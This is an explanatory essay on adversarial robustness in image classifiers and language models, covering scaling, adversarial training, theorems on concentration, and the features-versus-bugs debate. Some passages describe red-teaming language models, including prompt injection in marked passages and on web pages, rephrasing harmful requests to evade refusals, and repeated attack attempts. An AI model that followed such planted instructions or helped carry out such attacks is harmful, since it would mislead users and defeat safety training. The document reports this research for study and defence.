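Scale has improved robustness more on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about a billion weights, trained on about five billion examples, that classifies 71 per cent of attacked photographs correctly. That is more than 10 points better than earlier networks. The attacks, however, were limited to changes half as large as those allowed on CIFAR-10.

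Adversarial training also tends to make networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and only two were more accurate than their counterparts, by 0.4 percentage points each. On CIFAR-10, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 points. The most robust network gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary one. A company that expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the ordinary network, so the networks people use can be less robust than the best that researchers can build.

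### Larger language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness changes with scale in language models, as the Livermore team had done for image models. The group included two of the Go researchers, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave. They used models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, and trained most of them to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email. Each attack added a short string to the text and succeeded if it changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

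Size alone did not reliably help. On film reviews, an attack with white-box access succeeded against the smallest model nearly every time, but against a model with 12 billion weights less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Zaremba and colleagues also cite tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) in which models that had used more computation in their initial training tended to be less robust.

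Adversarial training was much more effective. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacker's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn, as some researchers had expected, but they needed more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process.

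Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender spends more on training. For the spam task, they fixed the attacker's success rate at 2 per cent and compared the two costs, which followed roughly the rule

attack cost = k × (training cost)^s.

For every size of model, s was less than 1. If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent four times as much on training would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. In that sense attackers had the advantage. But k was larger for larger models, so the same spending on defence gave more protection. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would cost more than defending it. This projection comes from models of up to 12 billion weights on one simple task, and nobody has shown that it holds for the much larger models that companies now sell.

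They also tested whether the training protected against attacks it had not covered. The models had learned to resist strings at the end of a text. When the attacker moved the string slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost more of it. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. A person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would presumably ignore it at the top too. The models' defence was narrower than that, though it was broader in larger models, an improvement that has not been shown for the repairs to the Go programs.

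### More time to think

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its operator can let it do so for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that OpenAI has since replaced.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage of text. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give some other answer, such as 42. Longer reasoning drove the attacker's success towards zero for any fixed amount of attacker effort. This held even when the attacker was a program that studied its failures and could try up to 25 times. Extra reasoning also reduced the attacker's success to zero in most tests where the attacker planted instructions on a web page.

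The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks. This matters because adversarial training protects best against attacks developers have anticipated, while extra reasoning does not require them to anticipate the attack. Extra reasoning also tends to improve a model's ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training tends to make an image network less accurate on ordinary images.

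There were several exceptions. Extra reasoning hardly helped when an attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it looked innocent. The researchers attribute this to vague rules about what the model should refuse, which longer reasoning cannot fix. Attackers who could alter the model's internal signals without limit also succeeded nearly every time. Some attacks worked by cutting the reasoning short. When a model reasoned for unusually long about a particular question, attacks succeeded more often than average, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

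OpenAI also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how long the model was allowed to reason. The table adds the chance of success that each average implies if every attempt is equally likely to work.

| Reasoning time | Average attempts per success | Implied chance per attempt | Successful attacks from other levels that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (shortest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
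| Level 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| Level 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| Level 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| Level 5 (longest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

Raising the reasoning time from shortest to longest roughly doubled a human attacker's work. This improvement is much less impressive than the one in the arithmetic tests. The vague content rules may explain some of the difference, and people may also be better attackers than the programs were.

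### When does thinking help?

Altered pictures were another exception. A version of o1 that could process images misread 46 per cent of a set of pictures designed to fool other AI systems, and still misread 39 per cent with the longest reasoning time. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation, which is that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. If an attack produces something quite unlike the training data, the model may misread it so badly that no amount of reasoning will correct the error.

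They give the example of an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. Their model could already reason at length, but its reasoning mentioned the snout four times, concluded that there wasn't one, and led to the wrong answer. After they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, its reasoning reflected what was in the picture and mentioned the snout 28 times.

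McDonald and colleagues ran a more systematic test on three similar models that answer questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. An attacker with white-box access altered a picture step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. These models do not reason at length, so as a crude substitute the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt, with an instruction to trust it over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times.

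With a large perturbation budget of 64 out of 255, the five repetitions raised the average number of search steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. When the researchers cut the budget to 16, which kept the altered pictures closer to ordinary ones, the lightly trained model benefited more than it had with the larger budget, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The hypothesis predicts both results, although repeating a sentence is a poor substitute for reasoning.

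The researchers also asked the same three models to reason step by step about 200 pictures altered to fool other systems. Their evidence that training makes reasoning more useful is less clear than they suggest. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the untrained model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one, and they counted only the last two gains as statistically significant. But the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is six pictures. The heavily trained model also did just as well on the altered pictures as on the originals, so the alterations were not lowering its accuracy, and reasoning helped it as it would on any picture. A model with 90 billion weights and no special defence provides better evidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 63.5 to 68.5 per cent on the original pictures, but only from 27 to 27.5 on the altered ones.

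Reasoning can undo a mistake if it has a source of information that the trick has not corrupted. A model that has to ignore a marked passage and do a sum still has the sum in front of it, but a model with a corrupted view of a picture may have nothing else to go on. Similarly, KataGo's search could not make up for a network that misjudged rings of stones. In people, looking longer at the Müller-Lyer lines does not correct a false belief about their lengths, but measuring them with a ruler does.

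### How the trends bear on the two readings

On the limit reading, attacks should take about the same effort as systems grow. Howe and colleagues found something close to this on some tasks for models without adversarial training, which is good evidence that size alone won't solve the problem. With adversarial training, attacks take more effort as models grow, as the ordinary-fallibility reading predicts. Since developers already use adversarial training, it would be odd to leave it out of "present methods".

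The rate of improvement is a better argument for a limit than the fact that weaknesses remain. Halving the removable loss takes 360 times as much computation, and no one will pay for many such steps, though this is not an absolute barrier. Evolution and a few years of looking at things give people a visual system that handles most of these pictures, without anything like 10³⁰ operations of training on attacks. Nobody attacked the people directly, but the comparison still suggests that current training is a very inefficient way to get robust vision. There are also theoretical reasons to expect robust networks to need more weights than merely accurate ones.

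However, an inefficient method can still make progress, and developers have found improvements other than scale. Amini and colleagues added 1.6 points to the record with almost no extra computation. The gains from reasoning time came from a change that developers had made for other reasons. These gains also give some support to Piekniewski, who suspected in 2016 that networks were vulnerable because their signals never loop back. A reasoning model does loop back, in a sense, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If that is why it resists some attacks, Piekniewski was partly right.

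### What a low success rate is worth

Even a steep fall in an attacker's success rate may leave a system unsafe, because he can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 9.5 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, the developer must cut the success rate to about one in 10,000. The 4.4 per cent rate implied by OpenAI's test at the longest reasoning time would give a human attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 15 tries.

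Real attempts are seldom independent, which can raise or lower the risk. Suppose a 1 per cent success rate means that one trick in 100 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who tries all 100 is then certain to succeed. If it instead means that one user in 100 has a badly configured agent, an attacker can target any of the other users indefinitely without success. A published average does not distinguish between these cases. Operators can also make repeated attempts harder by recording failed attacks and blocking whoever made them, but an attacker can avoid this by trying each user once. At a 0.1 per cent success rate, a message that reaches a million agents will still fool about a thousand of them.

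A measured failure rate also depends on how hard the testers tried. Zaremba and colleagues tested their own company's models and acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Qwen3.7-Plus did far worse on phishing emails once outside researchers tailored the emails to it. A low failure rate against a fixed list of attacks may only mean that the list is out of date. Newer models do seem to be improving on some harder tests. GPT-6 resisted scams with injected instructions better than GPT-5.4 did, but we can't tell from that comparison whether size, training or reasoning time made the difference, and GPT-6's failure rate was still far above one in 10,000.

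Very low failure rates are also hard to confirm. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of resisting 300 independent attacks, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score on 300 attacks therefore shows, with about 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attacks without a success, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

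## Do mathematical limits on robustness apply to brains as well?

In 2018 several research groups proved that, under certain assumptions, any classifier that makes occasional mistakes has a mistake very close to most of its inputs. A proof applies to everything that meets its assumptions, so these theorems support the claim that neural networks have hit a limit only if networks meet the assumptions and people don't. They would then be very strong evidence, since no amount of data or computation can overcome a proof.

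### How rare mistakes can be close to almost everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on the artificial task of deciding whether a point in 500-dimensional space, given as a list of 500 numbers, lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a targeted search found points that it misclassified. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest misclassified point was on average 0.18 away, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

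The reason is geometric, and it is easiest to see when the inputs follow a bell curve. Suppose each input is a list of n numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point with a share μ of the curve below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, because about 1 per cent of the curve lies below −2.33.

1. Suppose a classifier gets an input wrong whenever its first number is below t. Its error rate μ is then Φ(t), so t = Φ⁻¹(μ).
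2. An attacker who can move an input a distance ε can lower its first number by ε. He can therefore turn every input whose first number is below t + ε into a mistake. The share of such inputs is Φ(ε + Φ⁻¹(μ)).
3. A real classifier's mistakes will have some other shape. But a result from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, shows that no other shape with the same share μ has fewer inputs within a distance ε. A flat cut is the best case for the defender, much as a circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence.

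So for any classifier with error rate μ on such data,

share of inputs within ε of a mistake ≥ Φ(ε + Φ⁻¹(μ)).

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the right-hand side reaches one half when ε = 2.33. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 numbers, and a typical input of that size has length √3,072 ≈ 55. Half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33 of a misclassified input, which is about 4 per cent of the typical length. Doubling the distance to 4.65 raises that share to 99 per cent. As in the panda example, a random step of the same length would seldom reach a misclassified input.

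Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate | Distance within which half of all inputs have a mistake | As a share of typical length, n = 3,072 | As a share of typical length, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% | 1.5% |

Cutting the classifier's error rate from 1 per cent to one in a billion makes its mistakes ten million times rarer but only 2.6 times as far away.

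Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar bound for their spheres. They then trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and all came close to the greatest distance the bound allows. No other system with the same error rate could have been much more robust on this task.

### Does the proof cover people?

The derivation depends only on which inputs a classifier gets wrong and how common they are, not on any fact about neural networks. If the data follow a bell curve, the bound holds equally for a decision tree, a committee of experts, or a person who misreads 1 per cent of what she sees.

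Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, drew this consequence explicitly. They supposed that a generator produces each picture from a shorter list of d bell-curve numbers, and that it is smooth, meaning that a change to the list changes the picture by at most L times as much. If no category contains more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier at least

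1 − √(π/2) × e^(−(η/L)²/2)

of the pictures lie within a distance η of a picture that the classifier labels differently. For η = 2L this is 83 per cent. When d is large and L is not, a distance of 2L is small compared with the picture as a whole, and Fawzi and colleagues note that changes of that size would fool people too. They also ran the argument backwards. If human vision really does resist small changes, then natural pictures cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

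The theorem also implies that if two accurate classifiers nearly always agree, then for most pictures some small change alters both answers at once. One of the classifiers could be a person. The theorem guarantees only that such a change exists, so it is compatible with the finding that most attacks made on ordinary networks barely affect people.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes results about changes that alter a classifier's answer from results about changes that make the answer wrong. The bell-curve bound above concerns wrong answers, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier. The bound of Fawzi and colleagues concerns any change of answer, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, and therefore to the correct labels. If its guaranteed distance were tiny for ordinary photographs, most photographs would be a tiny step away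 from one that really shows something else. But a faint change does not turn a photograph of bananas into one of a crocodile. For ordinary photographs, then, either the theorem's assumptions fail or the guaranteed distance is too large to be alarming.

Even where a theorem applies, the attacker still has to find the mistake. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved bounds for inputs on spheres and in cubes, then listed ways around them. One is that finding the harmful change may take too much computation. People have roughly this protection, since nobody can calculate how to change a picture to mislead a brain. Another is to let the classifier answer "I don't know", as people often do. An attacker can still make the classifier useless by causing it to give that answer, but can less easily make it give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice.

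### Noisy pictures, where the assumption is true

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) created data that follow a bell curve exactly by adding bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in a photograph. The noisy copies follow this distribution whatever the photograph shows. If a classifier misreads a share μ of them, half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an image it misreads. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a 32-by-32 photograph is 5.5 away from the original.

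Ford and colleagues tested five networks and found that the networks' mistakes were nearly as far from the noisy copies as the theorem permits. Adversarial training improved robustness on small photographs, but mainly by reducing the number of mistakes in noise. A network's nearby mistakes therefore follow from the fact that it sometimes misclassifies noisy pictures.

The unaltered photographs roughly fitted the same pattern. With noise of σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1 per cent of the copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary between the two labels were flat, the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" would be 0.25 from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.19. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so a flat boundary does not explain everything.

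People also misread very noisy pictures, so the theorem applies to them, provided that a person always gives the same answer to the same picture. As an invented example, suppose that a network misreads 1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, and that people reach that rate only at σ = 0.5. Half of the network's noisy copies would then lie within 0.23 of a picture it misreads, and half of the people's would lie within 1.16 of one they misread. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a larger photograph is about 0.003 per value, which is less than one step on a 255-step scale. On these figures, a change too small to see would often be enough to make people misread a very noisy picture.

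That shows the same law can hold for people and networks while people remain far more robust. It doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, which concerns clear photographs and any wrong answer the attacker chooses. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that networks are much worse than people at recognizing noisy pictures. If so, the networks' mistakes must lie closer to the original pictures, and we still need to explain why networks make so many.

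### Measuring real pictures

For ordinary photographs, researchers have to check whether the data are concentrated, meaning that any region holding even a small share of the inputs is close to almost all the other inputs, as in the bell-curve example. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) defines a dataset's intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness any classifier could reach on it. The more concentrated the data, the lower the intrinsic robustness.

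Gilmer and colleagues made an early check on handwritten digits. They drew a flat boundary that cut off 1 per cent of the digits and treated everything beyond it as a hypothetical mistake. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest mistake of a real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, so mistakes can in principle be much further away.

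Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. They searched for a region that holds as many pictures as a real network gets wrong but has as few other pictures as possible within the attacker's reach. For attacks that limit the change to each value, they drew boxes around dense clusters of pictures and treated everything outside the boxes as a mistake. They then compared the best region they found with the robust networks of the time:

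| Data and attack | | Mistakes without an attack | Mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each value changed by up to 0.3 | Best region found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| Digits, total distance up to 1.5 | Best region found | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| | Trained network | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, each value changed by up to 8/255 | Best region found | 14.22% | 29.21% |
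| | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The network was close to the estimated limit in one of the two tests on digits, but on photographs it made far more mistakes than concentration requires. The estimated limit was also too pessimistic, because a better search could find a better region.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates concentration using flat boundaries instead of boxes. For a classifier that misreads 5 or 6 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the earlier method had put the achievable robustness at about 82 per cent. The new method put it above 93 per cent. The most robust network on the public ranking has a similar error rate on unaltered pictures, 6.4 per cent, but its robust accuracy is 75 per cent, and concentration can't account for a gap of that size.

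Fawzi and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10 agree. Their bound implied that a quarter of the pictures could be fooled by changes of at most 10 per cent of a picture's length as a vector. Changes of 0.02 per cent were enough to fool an ordinary network, and changes of 0.2 per cent were enough for an adversarially trained one. The real networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem required.

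One weakness of these measurements is that they place the imaginary mistakes without regard to what the pictures show. A real classifier is unlikely to make all its errors on one side of a flat boundary and get everything else right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any useful estimate of the limit must take the labels into account. Doing so may show that the true limit is lower than 93 per cent. Prescott and colleagues also admit that they have not built a classifier that reaches 93 per cent, and have shown only that concentration does not rule one out.

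Shafahi and colleagues had been more pessimistic. They suspected that photographs are harder to classify robustly than digits partly for fundamental reasons, since photographs are more varied and fill more of the space of possible inputs. They warned that the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us". The later measurements are evidence against that warning for small changes to CIFAR-10 images.

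Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more inputs does not in itself make a classifier less robust, contrary to a common impression. They considered enlarging every digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this has no real effect on the best achievable robustness, even though it multiplies the number of inputs. Doubling the picture's width and height doubles its length as a vector, but it also doubles the change an attacker needs. So having many light-sensitive cells in the eye does not by itself make people fragile, and the same is true of networks that read large photographs. They concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed. Every task has some limit, but where it lies depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

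### What robust learning costs

Other theorems concern how hard it is to learn a robust classifier when one exists. They are closer to what engineers experience, and most of them describe what a classifier needs or gives up to become robust.

Learning to resist attacks can require more data than learning to classify ordinary inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes of inputs that form bell-curve clouds around opposite centres. A learner who sees a single example can use its values as weights, which are then part signal and part noise. The noise largely cancels on ordinary inputs, so the classifier is accurate, but it doesn't cancel when an attacker aligns his change with the weights, as he did with the panda. To resist him, the learner has to average away the noise over many examples, and the number required grows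 roughly with √n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this growth, so a brain facing the same problem with no prior knowledge would also need more examples. This is a serious obstacle if data are scarce, but not if engineers can generate pictures by the million, as they did for the scaling experiments on CIFAR-10.

Robustness may also reduce accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In an example modelled on theirs, a classifier has one strong clue, either +1 or −1, that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. It also has 1,000 faint clues, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 whose mean is shifted by 0.1 towards the right answer. Averaging the faint clues gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can change every clue by 0.2 can make the average wrong 99.9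 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is still right 95 per cent of the time under the same attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the first method's accuracy with the second's robustness. In this example, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time without an attack can be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack.

This limit comes from the clues and applies to anyone who has to rely on them. A doctor with one good test and a thousand faint symptoms would face the same choice. If an attacker altered the faint symptoms, following them might not even be a mistake, since they really would favour the other diagnosis, and an ideal reasoner who didn't know about the attacker would follow them too. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the trade-off rests on a different definition of an adversarial example from theirs, and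 that the two definitions agree only when small changes never alter the right answer. As far as people can tell, small changes don't alter the right answer for most photographs. A way of sorting those photographs that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist, and adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on them because of the way they learn.

A third price is size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit noisy training examples almost perfectly. For a broad range of data, they proved that the sensitivity of such a model, meaning how fast its output can change as its input changes, is at least about

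√(examples × dimensions ÷ weights).

A model needs roughly as many weights as there are training examples just to fit the data. Its sensitivity is then around the square root of the number of dimensions, which is large for pictures. Reducing that sensitivity to an ordinary level takes about as many weights as the number of examples times the number of dimensions. In a calculation they called speculative, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet would need on the order of ten billion weights or more. The network that correctly classified 71 per cent of attacked ImageNet photographs has fewer, at one billion.

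The theorem limits how robust a network of a fixed size can be. It doesn't rule out robustness in larger networks, and companies already build very large ones for language models. Brains may also be large enough, since common estimates put the number of connections in a human brain at around 100 trillion. People may also need fewer connections than the theorem would require, because it applies to learners that memorize even the errors in their training labels, and people don't remember the label of everything they have seen.

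Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions in their field, that for some models an attacker can evade any filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. A human censor reading letters between two much cleverer people has a similar problem.

### Is any theorem about networks alone?

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, for any fixed number of layers and however wide those layers are. Daniely and Shacham had earlier proved something similar for another kind of network and shown that a standard search will find the examples. These proofs depend on the structure of a network, so they imply nothing about brains. They also leave open what training can achieve, because random weights are what a network has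 before training. Adversarial training has produced convolutional networks that resist most attacks on small photographs.

None of these theorems shows that trained networks face a barrier that people escape. An argument for such a barrier would have to start from how networks learn, and Gilmer and colleagues give a small example of how it might go. For their two spheres, they also built a simple network that could represent a perfect solution and whose weights they could check by calculation. With an endless supply of new examples, training found a perfect solution. With one million examples, it found a solution that made no mistakes on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples, because most of the important values in the network were outside the correct range. They then started the network from perfect weights and trained it on the limited data. Its average score kept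 improving, but within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again. Training had moved it away from a perfect solution because the score measured average confidence, which a few extremely rare mistakes hardly affect.

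## Does being fooled show a lack of understanding?

Even if no proof singles out neural networks, their odd mistakes may be evidence of what they have learned. After Pelrine's victory at Go, Marcus wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on massive data "without true depth". He added that the "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network and does not entail "conceptual depth". A blunter version of the argument is that a system that fails so strangely has learned surface patterns and has no concepts.

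The argument assumes, usually without stating it, that real understanding would rule out such failures. It also assumes that the patterns a network relies on when it is fooled have little to do with the subject. We can test the first assumption by checking whether people who clearly understand something still make mistakes. A 2019 experiment tested the second directly.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

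Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggested that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that really do go with their categories, and that attackers exploit these patterns. A feature, in their sense, is any quantity that one can calculate from a picture, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two categories, and write y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if

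average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker can make:

average of [min y × f(x + δ)] > 0, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the earlier example with one strong clue and 1,000 faint ones, only the strong clue is robust. The attacker's change of 0.2 lowers the strong clue's average from 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05) to 0.70. It also lowers each faint clue's average from 0.1 to −0.1, so the faint clues now tend to point to the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind of clue, whether or not the clue is robust.

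To find out whether photographs contain useful features that are not robust, the researchers took these steps:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new category and made a faint change that led the network to put the picture in it. A cat still looked like a cat to people, for example, but the network called it a deer.
3. They gave the altered picture the new label, "deer".
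4. They trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The changes had a total size of at most 0.5, on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1.73. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong. Yet the second network did far better than the 10 per cent that guessing would give on CIFAR-10:

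| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new category fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the most striking version, shown in the last row, every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore have called ordinary cats deer and got almost everything wrong. The second network was right 43.7 per cent of the time, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though it could have learned from the shapes instead.

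A network that calls the altered cat a deer is wrong about the animal, but it is responding to a pattern that goes with deer in ordinary photographs. The pattern holds in photographs the network has never seen, so it isn't a fluke of the training set. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the work shows "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". He and his colleagues argue that, for a network, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a clue than any other that predicts equally well.

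The result also helps to explain why attacks on one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar photographs could easily learn the same useful pattern. They would be unlikely to share errors that were like bugs in hastily written programs, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones most often fooled by attacks on the original network.

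So, at least for many attacks, the fooled networks have learned something real. A weaker form of Marcus's doubt still holds, because a faint pattern that accompanies deer is not what most people mean by the concept of a deer.

### What the critics found

Several researchers published comments on the experiment, and the original team replied to them together. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a more ordinary explanation for part of the random-label result. An attack that pushes a picture towards "deer" may add a trace of a deer's visible features. A linear classifier that used only robust features learned enough from such traces to get 23.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right. When it learned from the pictures with fixed label changes, it got only 6.8 per cent right, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the version with fixed label changes gave stronger evidence.

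In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the second network was simply copying the first. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these pictures, which were otherwise unaltered, got 49.7 per cent of ordinary pictures right. He also used a digit-reading network to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes pictures with these labels then read 91 per cent of handwritten digits correctly.

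In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the second network does copy the first, but that this was their point. The copy would not work on ordinary pictures unless the copied features were predictive. The experiments also differ. In Wallace's, the first network chose the labels, so they carried some of what it had learned. In the random-label experiment, the researchers chose the labels, so what the first network had learned could only have reached the second through the faint changes to the pictures.

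The most important criticism came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack to fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. The attack fooled its target 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a standard attack. He then repeated the experiment with fixed label changes. A network trained on pictures from the standard attack got 23.7 per cent of ordinary photographs right, while one trained on pictures from his attack got 2.5 per cent right. The second network had learned to go by the visible shapes, so it gave most photographs the shifted label.

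Some adversarial inputs are therefore plain bugs, peculiar to one network's weights. Nakkiran produced such bugs by training a network to tell almost entirely black pictures from almost entirely white ones, a task with no faint patterns to exploit. A tenth of the training labels were wrong, and once the network had memorized them, altering each pixel by 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture, though a simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs, and that fixing all of them would leave the other kind of weakness in place.

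In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often attacks exploit bugs and how often they use patterns in the data. They showed attacked pictures to four more networks trained like the target. If an attack also changed how those networks interpreted the picture, they counted it as using a pattern. Many of the weakest successful attacks exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly used patterns. Attacks that exploited bugs were also fragile. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures designed to exploit bugs, the target network returned to the right label about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for a standard attack.

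Another of the 2019 findings has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a network with good resistance to attack. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got 2.0 per cent robust accuracy against changes of 8 steps out of 255, compared with 61.6 per cent from adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained faint patterns. It seems nobody can yet remove the weakness just by cleaning the data.

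### Artefacts and the riddle of induction

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks the debate over whether to rely on patterns that predict well but that people can't see has considered only two options, noise and signal. He adds a third, the artefact, which is a by-product of the way an instrument or method handles its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was coming from, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes a cycling route where sunlight flickering through a stretch of forest reliably gave him a migraine aura. The aura was a reliable sign that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

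The faint patterns in photographs might be artefacts of deep learning in this sense, or they might be real properties that we aren't equipped to notice. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using similar patterns, spread across the whole molecule and too complex for people to grasp. If so, a scientist who refused to use patterns she couldn't see for herself would give up good predictions.

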